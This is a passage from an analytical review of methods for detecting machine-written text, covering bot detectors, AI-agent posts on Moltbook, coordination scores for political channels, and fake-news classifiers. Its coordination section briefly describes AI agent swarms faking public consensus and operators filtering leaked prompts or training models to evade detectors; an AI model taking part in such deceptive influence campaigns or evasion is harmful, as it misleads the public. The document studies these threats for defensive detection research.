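TRACE-Bot combines these sequences with the account's profile and the scores that Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR give its posts. It also feeds the text of the profile, but not of the posts, into GPT-2. Wang and colleagues tested it on fox8 and on BotSim-24, a collection of simulated bots that *BotSim* introduced. The table shows its accuracy when they removed some of the evidence.

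| Evidence used | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Everything except scores for posts | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Everything except action sequences | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Everything except profiles | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Profiles only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Action sequences only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Scores for posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profiles alone did as well on fox8 as TRACE-Bot's combination of all three kinds of evidence, and better on BotSim-24, although Wang and colleagues credit the combination for TRACE-Bot's reliability. Adding the scores for posts corrected two of the 456 verdicts in the fox8 test set. On their own, those scores wrongly flagged about 25% of the people as bots. Action sequences did fairly well on fox8, which comes from a real network, but were barely better than guessing on BotSim-24, where the simulation had produced the bots' actions.

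In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) found a similar imbalance in 2,432 Twitter accounts. A classifier that used account age, follower counts and other profile data had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used the text of the account's description and a single post. Using both gave 0.981. When Katyal rewrote the bots' posts to contain as many links, hashtags and mentions as human ones, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the profile classifier's hardly changed.

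Neither experiment measured lexical diversity. Katyal's text features are counts of things like words, links and exclamation marks, while GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT measure how predictable each post is. The results show that some text signals add little to a profile, but not whether the variety of an account's vocabulary would add more.

Repetition across posts is a more promising signal than variety within them. On Chirper, a social network for AI agents, *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) found that posts by the same account resembled one another more than they did in two comparison groups. The Chirper accounts kept repeating keywords from their profile descriptions. This fits the experiment by Nudo and colleagues, in which simulated users' replies generally became less varied than people's as the replies accumulated. But an account with an assigned personality and no events to react to may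 repeat itself more than one that responds to the news.

Similarity between accounts could also help detect bots. Penn Engineering's *Social media bots may appear human* describes a study that estimated 17 human attributes, such as age, gender and emotions, from the language of bots. Individual bots looked human, but they resembled one another. The narrow spread of fox8's detector scores also suggests that bots are alike. A platform has to compare many accounts at once to use this signal, and it would then probably also find the shared links, similar hashtags and constant replies to one another that exposed fox8.

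### How labels inflate scores

Profiles may seem so informative partly because of how researchers chose the accounts. Hays and colleagues found that a single yes/no question classified 98% of accounts correctly in one of the most widely used collections. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from a project on natural disasters. In another collection, checking for a verified badge classified 82% of accounts correctly. Its builders had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. Katyal's data have a similar weakness, since 46% of the people and 1% of the bots were verified. That difference alone gives an AUC of about 0.73.

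Such rules don't carry over to other accounts. Hays and colleagues took ten collections, trained a classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, using each account's numbers of followers, followed accounts, tweets and lists. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of bots and of people classified correctly, was 52% to 57% for six of the ten collections, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the better results came from collections that shared accounts or labelling methods with the training data. The lowest, 52%, was for the second older collection that Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues used, which also supplied a quarter of the human accounts for the fox8 tests. A profile classifier that beats a text classifier within one collection may therefore lose its advantage in another.

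TRACE-Bot's results can be doubted for the same reason. All the fox8 bots belonged to one network, and Wang and colleagues trained on some of them and tested on others. The human data also came from earlier years, so a classifier could separate the groups by topics or profile details that changed over time. BotSim-24 avoids some of these problems but relies on simulation. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, found that the bots they simulated with language models differed from both real bots and people in language and networks.

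Labels based on human judgement can also be biased. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to take an account for a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Each Reddit bot that Sun and colleagues studied had at least ten votes from users calling it a "good bot" or a "bad bot", so the sample leaves out bots that nobody recognised, which are the ones a detector is most needed for.

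To find out what text diversity contributes, researchers would need bots from several unrelated networks and people who posted about the same subjects in the same months, including some who use AI to write. The people in the fox8 tests wrote before ChatGPT existed, so those tests can't show how often a detector would mistake people for bots when they post with a chatbot's help.

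## Observations of live platforms

Researchers studying a live platform rarely know who or what wrote a post, so they can't measure how often a detector is right, as they can with labelled accounts. They can measure how much the posts repeat one another, but they need further evidence to show that the accounts are working together or that a language model wrote the text.

### Copied messages on Moltbook

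Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network meant for AI agents, programs that use a language model to act with little supervision. People register the agents and can give them a personality, but otherwise mostly watch. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analyses the network's first three and a half days, in January 2026, when 6,159 active agents produced 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments.

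Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of these messages. The most common message, a complaint about the amount of text and the energy it uses, appeared 2,623 times, and two versions of a cryptocurrency advertisement together appeared 2,765 times. Holtz reports that seven templates account for 16.1% of all messages, but the counts listed for the seven add up to 9,639, which is 7.5%.

The duplicates show that Moltbook was repetitive, but they are poor evidence about how language models write. A simple script can post the same advertisement thousands of times without a language model, and Holtz could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents rather than from people or simple bots.

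Holtz also compared the messages that were not duplicates, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two messages share divided by the number that occur in either. The average was 0.041. Two messages with 50 distinct words each would score about that if they shared four. Only 0.20% of the sampled pairs scored above 0.5, and Holtz concludes that agents copied templates word for word instead of adapting them.

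The result rules out widespread similarity, but not a sizeable campaign that reworded one text. If 4.5% of the distinct messages on Moltbook, nearly 4,000, were close variants of one another, pairs of them would make up only 0.2% of all pairs, because both messages in a pair have to belong to the group.

### What the word-frequency exponent measures

Holtz ranked Moltbook's words from the most to the least common and fitted a Zipf distribution, in which a word's frequency $f$ falls as a power of its rank $r$:

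$$f(r)\propto r^{-s}$$

The exponent $s$ was 1.70, compared with about 1 for typical English. At 1.70, the tenth most common word is a fiftieth as frequent as the most common one, rather than a tenth as frequent, as it would be with an exponent of 1. Holtz suggests that the steeper fall in frequency may reflect formulaic text.

Holtz's exponent of 1.70 can't hold for the most common words. If it held at every rank, a single word would make up nearly half of all the text on Moltbook, whereas "the" makes up only about 6% of ordinary English. The figure must mainly describe rarer words, whose frequency falls steeply in human text too. For example, Huang and colleagues found an exponent of 1.65 in informal human questions and answers after setting aside the 2,000 most common words. If Holtz fitted one line through all 92,297 different words, nearly all the points were rare words. The appropriate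 human figure would then be closer to 1.65 than to 1, which would leave little difference between Moltbook and human text to explain.

Duplicates probably explain even less. Copying every message equally often would leave the exponent unchanged, because all the frequencies would rise by the same factor. Copying only some messages makes their words more frequent than the rest. Suppose that removing the duplicates would lower the counts of common words by 34.1% and leave the counts of the rarest words alone. Between two ranks that differ by a factor of 10,000, the exponent would fall by

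$$\frac{-\ln(1-0.341)}{\ln 10{,}000}\approx 0.05$$

The true effect could be larger, because duplicates may be longer than other messages and some text on Moltbook repeats itself in a loop. Word pairs from one four-word phrase occur about 81,000 times. But by the same calculation, copies would have to make up more than 99% of the text to raise the exponent from 1 to 1.70. Holtz left the duplicates in, so a direct test would be to remove them and fit the exponent again, over the same range of ranks as for a human collection.

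### Moltbook compared with Reddit

In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared five Moltbook communities, on consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and personal confessions, with the Reddit communities of the same names. Over two weeks from late January 2026, they collected 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit.

| Average per text | Moltbook | Reddit |
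|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio, posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Words, posts | 224 | 230 |
| Type-token ratio, comments | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, comments | 74 | 45 |

Posts on Moltbook and Reddit were about equally long, and their average TTR did not differ significantly, but the spread of the ratios did. Goyal and colleagues report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.21, which means that the best single threshold would flag 21 percentage points more posts on one platform than on the other. For example, it might flag 50% of Moltbook posts and 29% of Reddit posts, which is far too many false alarms for practical use.

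Agents also used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", which made up 31% of the words in the average Moltbook post and 42% on Reddit. Function words recur more than other words, so using fewer of them should raise the TTR. Since the agents' TTR was no higher, they may have repeated their content words more than people did.

For comments, the agents' ratio of different words to total words is significantly lower in the statistical sense, but their comments were 64% longer, and longer texts tend to have lower ratios. If the number of different words grows as comment length to the power 0.9, Reddit comments as long as the agents' (74 words) would have a ratio of about 0.84, below the agents' 0.86, so the comparison doesn't show that agents had a less varied vocabulary. Even without correcting for length, the difference corresponds to an AUC of only 0.55. Average word length separates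 the two groups better, with an AUC of about 0.69, because agents used longer words.

A few very active accounts could also distort these averages. The top 1% of agents, about 50 accounts, wrote 47.7% of the Moltbook text, and the busiest posted 4,219 times in two weeks. The busiest Reddit user posted 216 times. Goyal and colleagues therefore recalculated many of the differences with a limit on texts per author, with equal weight for every author, and without the most active 1%. Agents still used longer words and fewer emotion and function words. But they do not list recalculated results for TTR, so the Moltbook ratios may largely describe a few dozen accounts.

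#### Why the communities looked alike

Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of the five communities a text came from. The classifier was right for 60.3% of the Moltbook texts and 74.1% of the Reddit ones. This could be another case where, in large collections, machine texts resemble each other more than human texts do.

However, 33.8% of the agents posted in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When Goyal and colleagues excluded these authors, accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and hardly changed on Reddit. They conclude that the similarity between communities came mainly from shared authors, not from the language of AI agents itself. Copying is another possible reason for the similarity. An advertisement that appears in all five communities doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, and excluding the agents that post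 in several communities would remove many such advertisements.

Individual agents were easier to recognise than individual people. Given ten texts from each of 50 authors, a classifier identified the right author 80.0% of the time for agents on Moltbook and 30.4% of the time for people on Reddit. Posts by one agent therefore have a good deal in common. This similarity limits how much a detector gains from averaging scores over more posts, but it could help a detector that looks for repetition across an account's posts.

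Another classifier distinguished Moltbook texts from Reddit texts with 95.2% accuracy, but Goyal and colleagues warn that it has not been shown to find AI text on a human platform. They also cite Li, who found that only a minority of active agents were genuinely autonomous. Even when a person asked an agent for a post, though, a language model may have written it.

### A coordination score for Telegram and Reddit

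Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, looked for signs of coordination in political posts. Their data consist of 353,223 records from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities. The records cover six topics, including the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the 2025 NATO summit, though only the two war topics have Reddit data. For each source and topic, they calculated four measures:

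- Lexical diversity, $D$, is MATTR with a window of 500 words, which usually spans several messages.
- Burstiness, $B$, here refers to posting times. If the gaps between a source's posts average $\mu$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, burstiness equals $(\sigma-\mu)/(\sigma+\mu)$. It is −1 for perfectly regular posting, about 0 for posting at random times and close to 1 for posting in sharp spikes.
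- Repeated rhetoric, $R$, is the average Jaccard similarity between a channel's 100 most common three-word phrases and those of each other channel.
- Semantic similarity, $H$, is the average similarity between the embeddings of up to 800 of the source's messages.

They rescaled each measure so that the lowest source on a topic scores 0 and the highest scores 1. They then combined the rescaled values, marked with hats, into a "Synthetic Narrative Coordination Score":

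$$\mathrm{SNC}=0.25\,\hat H+0.25\,\hat B+0.25\,\hat R-0.25\,\hat D$$

The score can range from −0.25 to 0.75. Lexical diversity is subtracted because Antonakaki and Ioannidis regard a varied vocabulary as a sign of independent writing.

IntelSlava, a pro-Russian news channel, ranked first on four of the six topics, with scores between 0.45 and 0.60. Its MATTR was between 0.52 and 0.54 on the two main topics, the lowest among the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis treat as English-language. It also posted in the sharpest bursts of any Telegram channel. Rybar, a pro-Russian channel on military affairs, ranked last among the Telegram channels on every topic.

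#### Why Rybar ranked last

Rybar writes in Russian, which affects two of the four measures. The many word endings in Russian raise MATTR, just as Hindi endings raise TTR. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore leave Rybar out of their comparison of lexical diversity, but they include its MATTR in the combined score. Russian phrases also can't match English ones, so Rybar's score for repeated rhetoric is close to zero however closely its messages follow those of other channels.

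Together, these two effects can lower a channel's score by up to 0.5. On the war in Ukraine, Rybar scored 0.04 and IntelSlava 0.45. Language probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because Rybar also posted at much steadier intervals, but it could, since the gap is smaller than 0.5. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could estimate the effect of language by translating all the messages into one language before calculating the score.

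Rybar had the highest semantic similarity of the Telegram channels on most topics, but its overall rank was low. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude from this that no single measure is enough and that a combined score is more robust. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because two of the four measures were invalid for Rybar and including them made the combined score inaccurate too.

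#### What a high score means

The data also suggest an innocent explanation for each measure:

- The phrase "president donald trump" occurred in five of the six channels on both main topics. Any channel that reports on American policy would use it.
- r/CredibleDefense, a Reddit community about military affairs, had a semantic similarity of 0.51 on the Ukraine topic, higher than any Telegram channel. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute this to its specialist vocabulary.
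- r/news and r/PoliticalDiscussion were the burstiest Reddit communities because people comment heavily when news breaks.
- The Reddit communities had lower MATTR than the Telegram channels. By this measure alone, ordinary discussion would look more coordinated than political broadcasting.

Because of the rescaling, some source always gets the highest score, even if none coordinate. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had no list of known campaigns to test the score against, so they judged it by whether the rankings stayed similar from topic to topic. One would also expect similar rankings if each channel simply had a lasting style, especially since several of the periods overlap.

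They acknowledge that their method can't prove that a language model generated a message. The data include no texts of known machine origin, so nothing in them links a high score to AI authorship. The word "synthetic" in the score's name reflects an unconfirmed hypothesis about these channels.

### Repetition, coordination and machine authorship

Repetitive text, coordinated accounts and machine authorship can each occur without the other two. The table shows some typical combinations.

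| Example | Repetitive text | Coordinated accounts | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game that posts a fixed message whenever someone joins | Yes | No | No |
| Many users reposting a headline when news breaks | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Paid people posting from a shared script | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| AI agents pursuing one goal in varied words | No | Yes | Yes |
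| One person posting a chatbot's answer | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| The duplicated messages on Moltbook | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two examples were familiar long before chatbots. *Content-Driven Detection of Campaigns in Social Media* (Lee, Caverlee and colleagues, 2011) mentions both automatic messages from other applications and flurries of reposted headlines. The headlines would also look synchronized, since many people post the same words at nearly the same time without coordinating.

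*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns on several continents that imitated grassroots support, and found similar patterns in all of them. It argues that the people hired for such campaigns have little personal commitment to the cause, so many don't bother to invent distinct personas or vary their behaviour between accounts. Low variety across a group of accounts might therefore come from a campaign run by humans.

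Language models can take over that effort. Annett Heft, a researcher quoted by the Weizenbaum Institute, says they could make campaigns with carefully written narratives much easier and cheaper. CASA's *AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy* describes groups of agents that could produce diverse posts suited to their context while coordinating with each other. A filter that looked for low variety would miss such a group if its output stayed varied over many posts, but in the experiments with simulated users, the variety often didn't last.

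Evidence of coordination can come from behaviour instead of wording. ISI's *Detecting influence campaigns on X with AI and network science* describes a project that used 49 million tweets from verified campaigns in six countries. The researchers compared accounts on five habits: retweeting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags in the same order, quickly retweeting the same users, and posting similar text. Only the last depends on how an account words its posts, so varying the wording would not affect the other four.

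idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026) describes a proposal by Schroeder and colleagues to look for "statistically unlikely coordination" instead of moderating posts one by one. This requires a baseline for how often unconnected accounts act together. In the data of Antonakaki and Ioannidis, all six Telegram channels posted about Ukraine in the same six-hour period 21.5% of the time, although some support Russia and others Ukraine. They were following the same war, so simultaneous activity alone is weak evidence of planning.

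Investigators can look for traces of the generation process to show that a machine wrote the text. Posts containing ChatGPT's refusals exposed the fox8 bots. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines leaked prompt instructions in an AI-driven influence campaign, along with repeated text and a method for attributing text to particular models. A leaked instruction is much stronger evidence of machine authorship than a low diversity score, because people writing their own posts have no reason to include one. But an operator can filter out such leaks, so their absence doesn't show that people wrote the posts.

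### Planted messages and the 2024 election

Grimme, Pohl and colleagues pointed out in *Lost in Transformation* that simple similarity measures may no longer find a campaign if a model words every message differently. One alternative is to score each message on how likely it is to be machine-written, then look for groups of messages with high scores.

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) tested this approach on small campaigns by planting GPT-generated messages among real posts, which provided known machine text in a realistic setting. The neural model RoBERTa performed best of the message-level detectors compared. Grouping the classifications by user, time and topic then revealed clear patterns from the planted campaigns.

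An example shows why grouping posts helps. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and a topic attracts 200 posts in an hour. If people wrote them all, the detector would flag about 10, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If a model wrote 40 of the posts, the detector would flag about 32 of those and 8 human posts. The total of 40 would be clearly abnormal, even though one flag in five would be wrong.

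The detector can produce the same total without any machine posts if it makes more mistakes on some topics than on others. It would also produce 40 flags on a topic where it wrongly flags 20% of human posts. This is a realistic risk because the detectors tested by Xia and colleagues lost most accuracy on new subjects. People who copy a slogan or have a chatbot tidy up their posts could also cause a cluster of flags.

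The study's second part applied the method to real posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Grimme reports increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. This is weaker evidence than the test with planted messages, because the real posts aren't labelled as human or AI-generated. AI content may well have increased, but a change of topics as the election approached could also have raised the number of false alarms. To check this, one could run the same detector on posts about the 2020 election, when language models wrote hardly any posts, and see whether the flags increase there too.

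Grouping may help even when a detector is poor. On posts by models trained to imitate social media users, the detectors of Dawkins and colleagues caught as few as 13% while flagging 1% of human posts. At those rates, a detector would flag about seven of 200 posts if a model wrote 40 of them, and two if people wrote them all. But roughly one in 220 human groups would also get seven or more flags by chance. A platform that checked 10,000 groups of this size a day would get more than 40 false alarms, so it would need further evidence, such as shared links, before acting against the accounts.

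## Studies of true and false news

A perfect detector of machine text would still be a poor filter for false news, because people also write false articles and language models also write true ones. Authorship and truth are separate questions, which gives four cases:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | A reporter's accurate account of a council meeting | An invented scandal on a hoax website |
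| Machine author | A weather report generated from correct data | An article with a made-up quotation |

A fake-news filter has to separate the columns of this table, but a detector of machine text separates only the rows. A diversity statistic could still help the filter if false articles were more or less varied than true ones by the same kind of author, or if machine-written articles contained false claims more often than human ones. There is little good evidence that variety differs, but there is better evidence that the frequency of false claims does, at least in American newspapers.

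### False articles by people

Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, compared 75 political articles from established news organizations with 75 from websites known for false stories and 75 from satirical sites. They concluded that fake articles were shorter and more repetitive than real ones. A classifier using TTR and the numbers of words, nouns and quotations told the two apart with 71% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

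Their own results contradict the claim about repetition. They list a higher TTR for fake articles than for real ones, both in this collection and in a smaller one of 71 widely shared election stories, and they define TTR in the usual way, so a higher value means less repetition. The listed result is plausible because the fake articles were shorter, which tends to raise TTR.

The accuracy of 71% is also weak evidence that falsehood affects style. All four features depend on length, so the classifier may mostly have measured article length. Horne and Adalı also picked the features that differed most in the same articles they later used to test the classifier, which tends to inflate accuracy. The fake and real articles came from different websites, and a classifier can learn to tell websites apart without learning anything about truth. Accuracy was higher, at 91%, for separating satire from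 real news, which suggests that the features distinguish kinds of writing.

*Fake News Theories* (Cao, Metzger and Zafarani, September 2026), which turns theories of persuasion and deception into measurable features of news articles, reports "reduced lexical and syntactic diversity" in fake news. This finding is based on a readability score, the Flesch-Kincaid Reading Ease, which depends only on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. For example, "The cat sat. The cat sat. The cat sat." and "The cat sat. A dog ran. His son hid." get the same score, although the TTR is 0.33 for the first and 1 for the second.

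The readability result leaves it unclear whether fake news was easier or harder to read than true news. Cao and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of more complex text, but on the standard scale a higher score means easier text. They also report in one place that fake news was less complex, and in another that higher complexity made their classifier more likely to label a text fake.

Cao and colleagues' ten features of an article's content had a combined AUC of 0.79 on a collection of COVID-19 news. A classifier based on the frequencies of individual words reached 0.96, but they point out that it may have learned topics and names specific to the data. The ten features' order of importance also changed a lot between collections, with a rank correlation of only 0.17 between two of them. A filter built on one collection may therefore rely on features that hardly matter in another.

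#### A Korean sample matched by subject

A fairer test compares true and false articles about the same events. *Measuring Falseness in News Articles Based on Concealment and Overstatement* (Lee and Lee, 2024) compares 43 false and 43 true articles from a Korean fact-checking website, which linked to both kinds for each issue. Journalists wrote all of them, so the false ones were mostly bad reporting rather than inventions by hoax websites. The TTR was 0.595 for the false articles and 0.501 for the true ones, the opposite of what one would expect if false news were more repetitive.

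Length could explain this too. The false articles contained 14,555 tokens in total and the true ones 23,726, or about 338 and 552 per article. Under Heaps' law with exponent $\beta$, lengthening the false articles to match the true ones would change their TTR to

$$0.595\times\Big(\frac{552}{338}\Big)^{\beta-1}$$

With an exponent of 0.65, this is 0.50, the same as for the true articles. With an exponent of 0.8, which may suit short articles better, it is 0.54, and length explains a little over half of the gap. Both groups contain 43 articles, so the calculation is the same whether the published ratios are averages over articles or were computed from each group's pooled text.

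Lee and Lee suggest that the true articles may have been longer because many of them were copies of the fact-checkers' full account of the issue. MATTR would show whether any difference in vocabulary remains once length is accounted for.

They had more success with measures that compare an article with that full account. "Concealment" is the share of the account's nouns missing from the article, and "overstatement" is the share of the article's nouns missing from the account. For example, if the account has five different nouns, the article has four, and three appear in both, concealment is 0.4 and overstatement is 0.25. A simple classifier separated true from false articles with 92% accuracy using these two numbers. The copied articles made the task easier, since a copy shares nearly all its nouns with the original. The method also requires someone to have established the facts already,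 so it can't replace a fact-checker.

### Why machine text gives away its author

Early work on machine-written fake news treated authorship and truth as nearly the same question. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and website. They trained a version of Grover to detect these articles, and it was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. But they labelled the training articles only as human or machine, and the human ones all came from real news sites, so the detector had no examples from which to learn to tell true machine-written articles from false ones.

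Zellers and colleagues attribute part of the detector's success to the sampling cut-off. With top-p sampling at 0.96, a program never picks a word from the least probable 4% of the distribution. The probability that a person writing $n$ words would also avoid that region is about $0.96^n$, which is 1.7% for 100 words. The absence of improbable words is therefore good evidence that a machine wrote the text. But the cut-off also removes these words when the model writes an accurate weather report, so their absence is not evidence that a text is false.

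They acknowledge that machines can also write true news, and that their detectors rely on statistical patterns in the text instead of checking evidence. Human readers can also be misled by style. In their experiment, people rated articles from propaganda websites at 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, but rated Grover's versions of such articles at 2.42 because the style was smoother.

### True and false text from the same model

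Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether a detector could judge truth when a machine was involved in both the true and the false text. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and diversity statistics are among its oldest tools. Schuster and colleagues expected a language model's true and false statements to be similar in style, because the model generates both by the same procedure, whereas people often write differently when they lie.

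For their first dataset, they took CNN articles that came with questions about their content, and had Grover answer the questions in a sentence added to the end of the article. They removed the sentence containing the real answer so that a detector couldn't compare the two. People then discarded the 29% of answers that were nonsensical and labelled the rest true or false. This imitates two users of the same writing assistant, one who keeps only its correct suggestions and one who keeps only its errors.

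The second dataset simulates tampering with real news. Schuster and colleagues took New York Times articles, deleted some occurrences of "not" or "no", and inserted the same number of negations elsewhere, where GPT-2 gave them a high probability. The original articles counted as real and the altered ones as fake.

They trained Grover's detector separately for each task. The table also includes two tests of whether it could recognise machine text.

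| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human articles and human articles with one machine sentence added | 95% |
| Human answers and machine answers | 83% |
| True and false machine answers | 71% |
| Original articles and articles with ten changed negations | 65% |
| Original articles and articles with two changed negations | 53% |

The detector could find a single machine-written sentence at the end of a long human-written article, so its failures to tell true text from false don't come from a general inability to notice small changes. But comparing 95% with 53% exaggerates the difference between judging authorship and judging truth, because the altered articles contain almost no machine text. The fairest comparison is 83% for authorship against 71% for truth, since both tasks involve short answers to questions about the same kind of article.

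Even the 71% partly reflects answer length. An answer counted as false if it contained at least one false statement, and longer answers have more room for one. A classifier that used only answer length was 56% accurate, and the detector's accuracy fell to 62% on false answers of up to ten words.

No detector is needed to work out how the experiment with negations affects diversity statistics. If someone deletes one "not" and inserts another elsewhere, every word occurs as often as before, so the TTR, word entropy and Simpson index are identical for the true and the false article, whatever their length. MATTR can change slightly because the word has moved, but the change can't be used to tell which version is true.

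Access to outside information helped much more than attention to style. One volunteer who judged the machine answers from the text alone scored an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. Another, who could look up facts, scored 0.84. There was only one person in each condition, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

The altered articles also have noisy labels, because adding a negation doesn't always make a statement false. Schuster and colleagues examined the altered articles that people had taken for real and found that the negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them. Some of the articles the detector seemed to get wrong may therefore still have been true.

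### Newer models

The detectors and models in these experiments date from 2019, and the argument might not hold for models that follow instructions. A request for a persuasive hoax could produce a different style from a request for a neutral report. A detector might then use that difference to separate false text from true, though this might not work if someone asked for a hoax in neutral language.

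Later studies show that fake-news detectors confuse authorship with truth. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors were nearly perfect at flagging machine-written fake news but did much worse on fake news written by people. One would expect similar results on both if the detectors were responding to falsehood. Lai (2026) notes in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* that the same study found the detectors also labelled real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it, which is the error to expect from a filter that treats machine text as false.

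The choice of training articles affects how serious the problem is. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) tested detectors on real and fake articles by both humans and machines. Detectors trained only on human articles could also find machine-written fakes, while detectors whose fake examples all came from machines did worse on human-written fakes. If every fake article in the training data is machine-written, a detector can score well by recognising machine text, without learning anything about human-written fakes. The paper therefore recommends training on human articles alone.

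The experiment with true and false machine text could be repeated with a newer dataset from 2025. For *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 rewrite thousands of real and fake articles, mostly about celebrities, to study how news recommendation systems rank them. Both models paraphrased the real and fake articles, and also wrote freer versions of the fake ones under instructions to be convincing. Hu and colleagues made no freer versions of the real articles because these might no longer be true.

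Only the paraphrases allow a fair comparison of true and false news. A detector that separated the freer fakes from the paraphrased real articles might be detecting only how much freedom the model had. Even among paraphrases, some differences between the human originals could remain. A good test would also measure the originals and check whether paraphrasing reduces the gap between true and false articles.

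Current language models can also classify articles as true or false directly, and can use world knowledge as well as style to do so. Lai gave four models the text of real news articles and asked whether each was real or fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled real entertainment news as fake more often than real hard news, by 8.8 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a gap of 10.1 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

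To test whether style was responsible, Lai had the entertainment stories rewritten in the style of hard news but with the same main claims. The verdicts changed only slightly and inconsistently. In a sample of the errors, the models tended to treat claims about private lives as unverifiable and entertainment journalism as less reliable in general. So a system that doesn't rely on style can still reject true articles because of their subject.

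People don't seem able to recognise machine text reliably themselves. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants rated news texts on two separate scales, one for human or machine authorship and one for whether the news was legitimate or fake. They could not reliably tell human text from the output of any of the six models tested. Separate scales are a good design for detectors too, because a rating on a single scale from "real" to "fake" doesn't show whether a person or program is judging authorship or legitimacy.

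### Errors in American newspapers

Authorship could still be useful evidence if machine-written articles contain more false claims in practice. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The team also ran it on 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged five. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but other tests also found very few false positives.

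AI use was more common in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 (9.3% of articles) than in larger ones (1.7%), and in non-English articles (31%) than in English ones (8%). Weather was the subject with the most AI text. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed AI use.

Russell and colleagues checked the facts in 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. The AI articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain one (95% confidence interval about 3 to 20). The samples are small, but chance alone can't plausibly explain the difference.

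The comparison doesn't show that AI caused all the additional errors. A newspaper with few editors may use AI more and check its articles less, in which case its human-written articles would also contain more mistakes than average. The cause doesn't matter much for finding errors, as long as the correlation holds.

#### Choosing which articles to check

Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what newspapers publish, so even an imperfect clue can save them a lot of work. Suppose 10,000 articles have the audit's mix of authors and its error rates:

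| Label | Articles | With a false claim | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 524 | 215 | 309 |
| Human-written | 9,085 | 454 | 8,631 |
| Mixed | 391 | Unknown | Unknown |

Leaving the mixed articles aside, a fact-checker who checked 524 AI-generated articles would find about 215 with false claims. That is about six times as many as in 524 articles chosen at random, which would include about 36.

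A detector built on diversity statistics could also help filter false news, though less than Pangram. In tests by Shan and colleagues, a classifier with 14 simple features detected 91% of generated texts and wrongly flagged 5% of human ones. If it did as well on newspapers, and its errors were unrelated to an article's accuracy, about 23% of the articles it flagged would contain a false claim. That is less than the 41% among articles labelled by Pangram, but more than three times the average of 7%.

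Using the same label as a verdict would mean rejecting 309 articles in which a check would find no false claim, more than half of those labelled as AI-generated. It would also mean accepting 454 human articles that do contain one, two thirds of all the articles with known errors. The label raises the chance that an article contains a false claim from 7% to 41%, which is a good reason to check the article but not enough to conclude that anything in it is wrong.

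The label also doesn't help to find the mistake. One article that Russell and colleagues checked said that 52% of adult women in the United States were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The correct figure was 19%. Correcting the number would leave the TTR and word entropy unchanged, as long as neither number occurs elsewhere in the article, so someone has to look up the figure to tell which version is right.

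The correlation may also be much weaker where people spread false news on purpose. The audit measured errors that newspapers published, mostly with no sign of intent to deceive. Its error rates depend on how carefully newsrooms edited AI text in the summer of 2025, and better models or stricter editing could reduce the difference. Someone running a disinformation campaign could write the false articles by hand, or train a model on human news so that detectors miss its output. A fact-checker who started with flagged articles would then reach the campaign's articles last.

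## Surveys of machine text online, and the effects of filtering it

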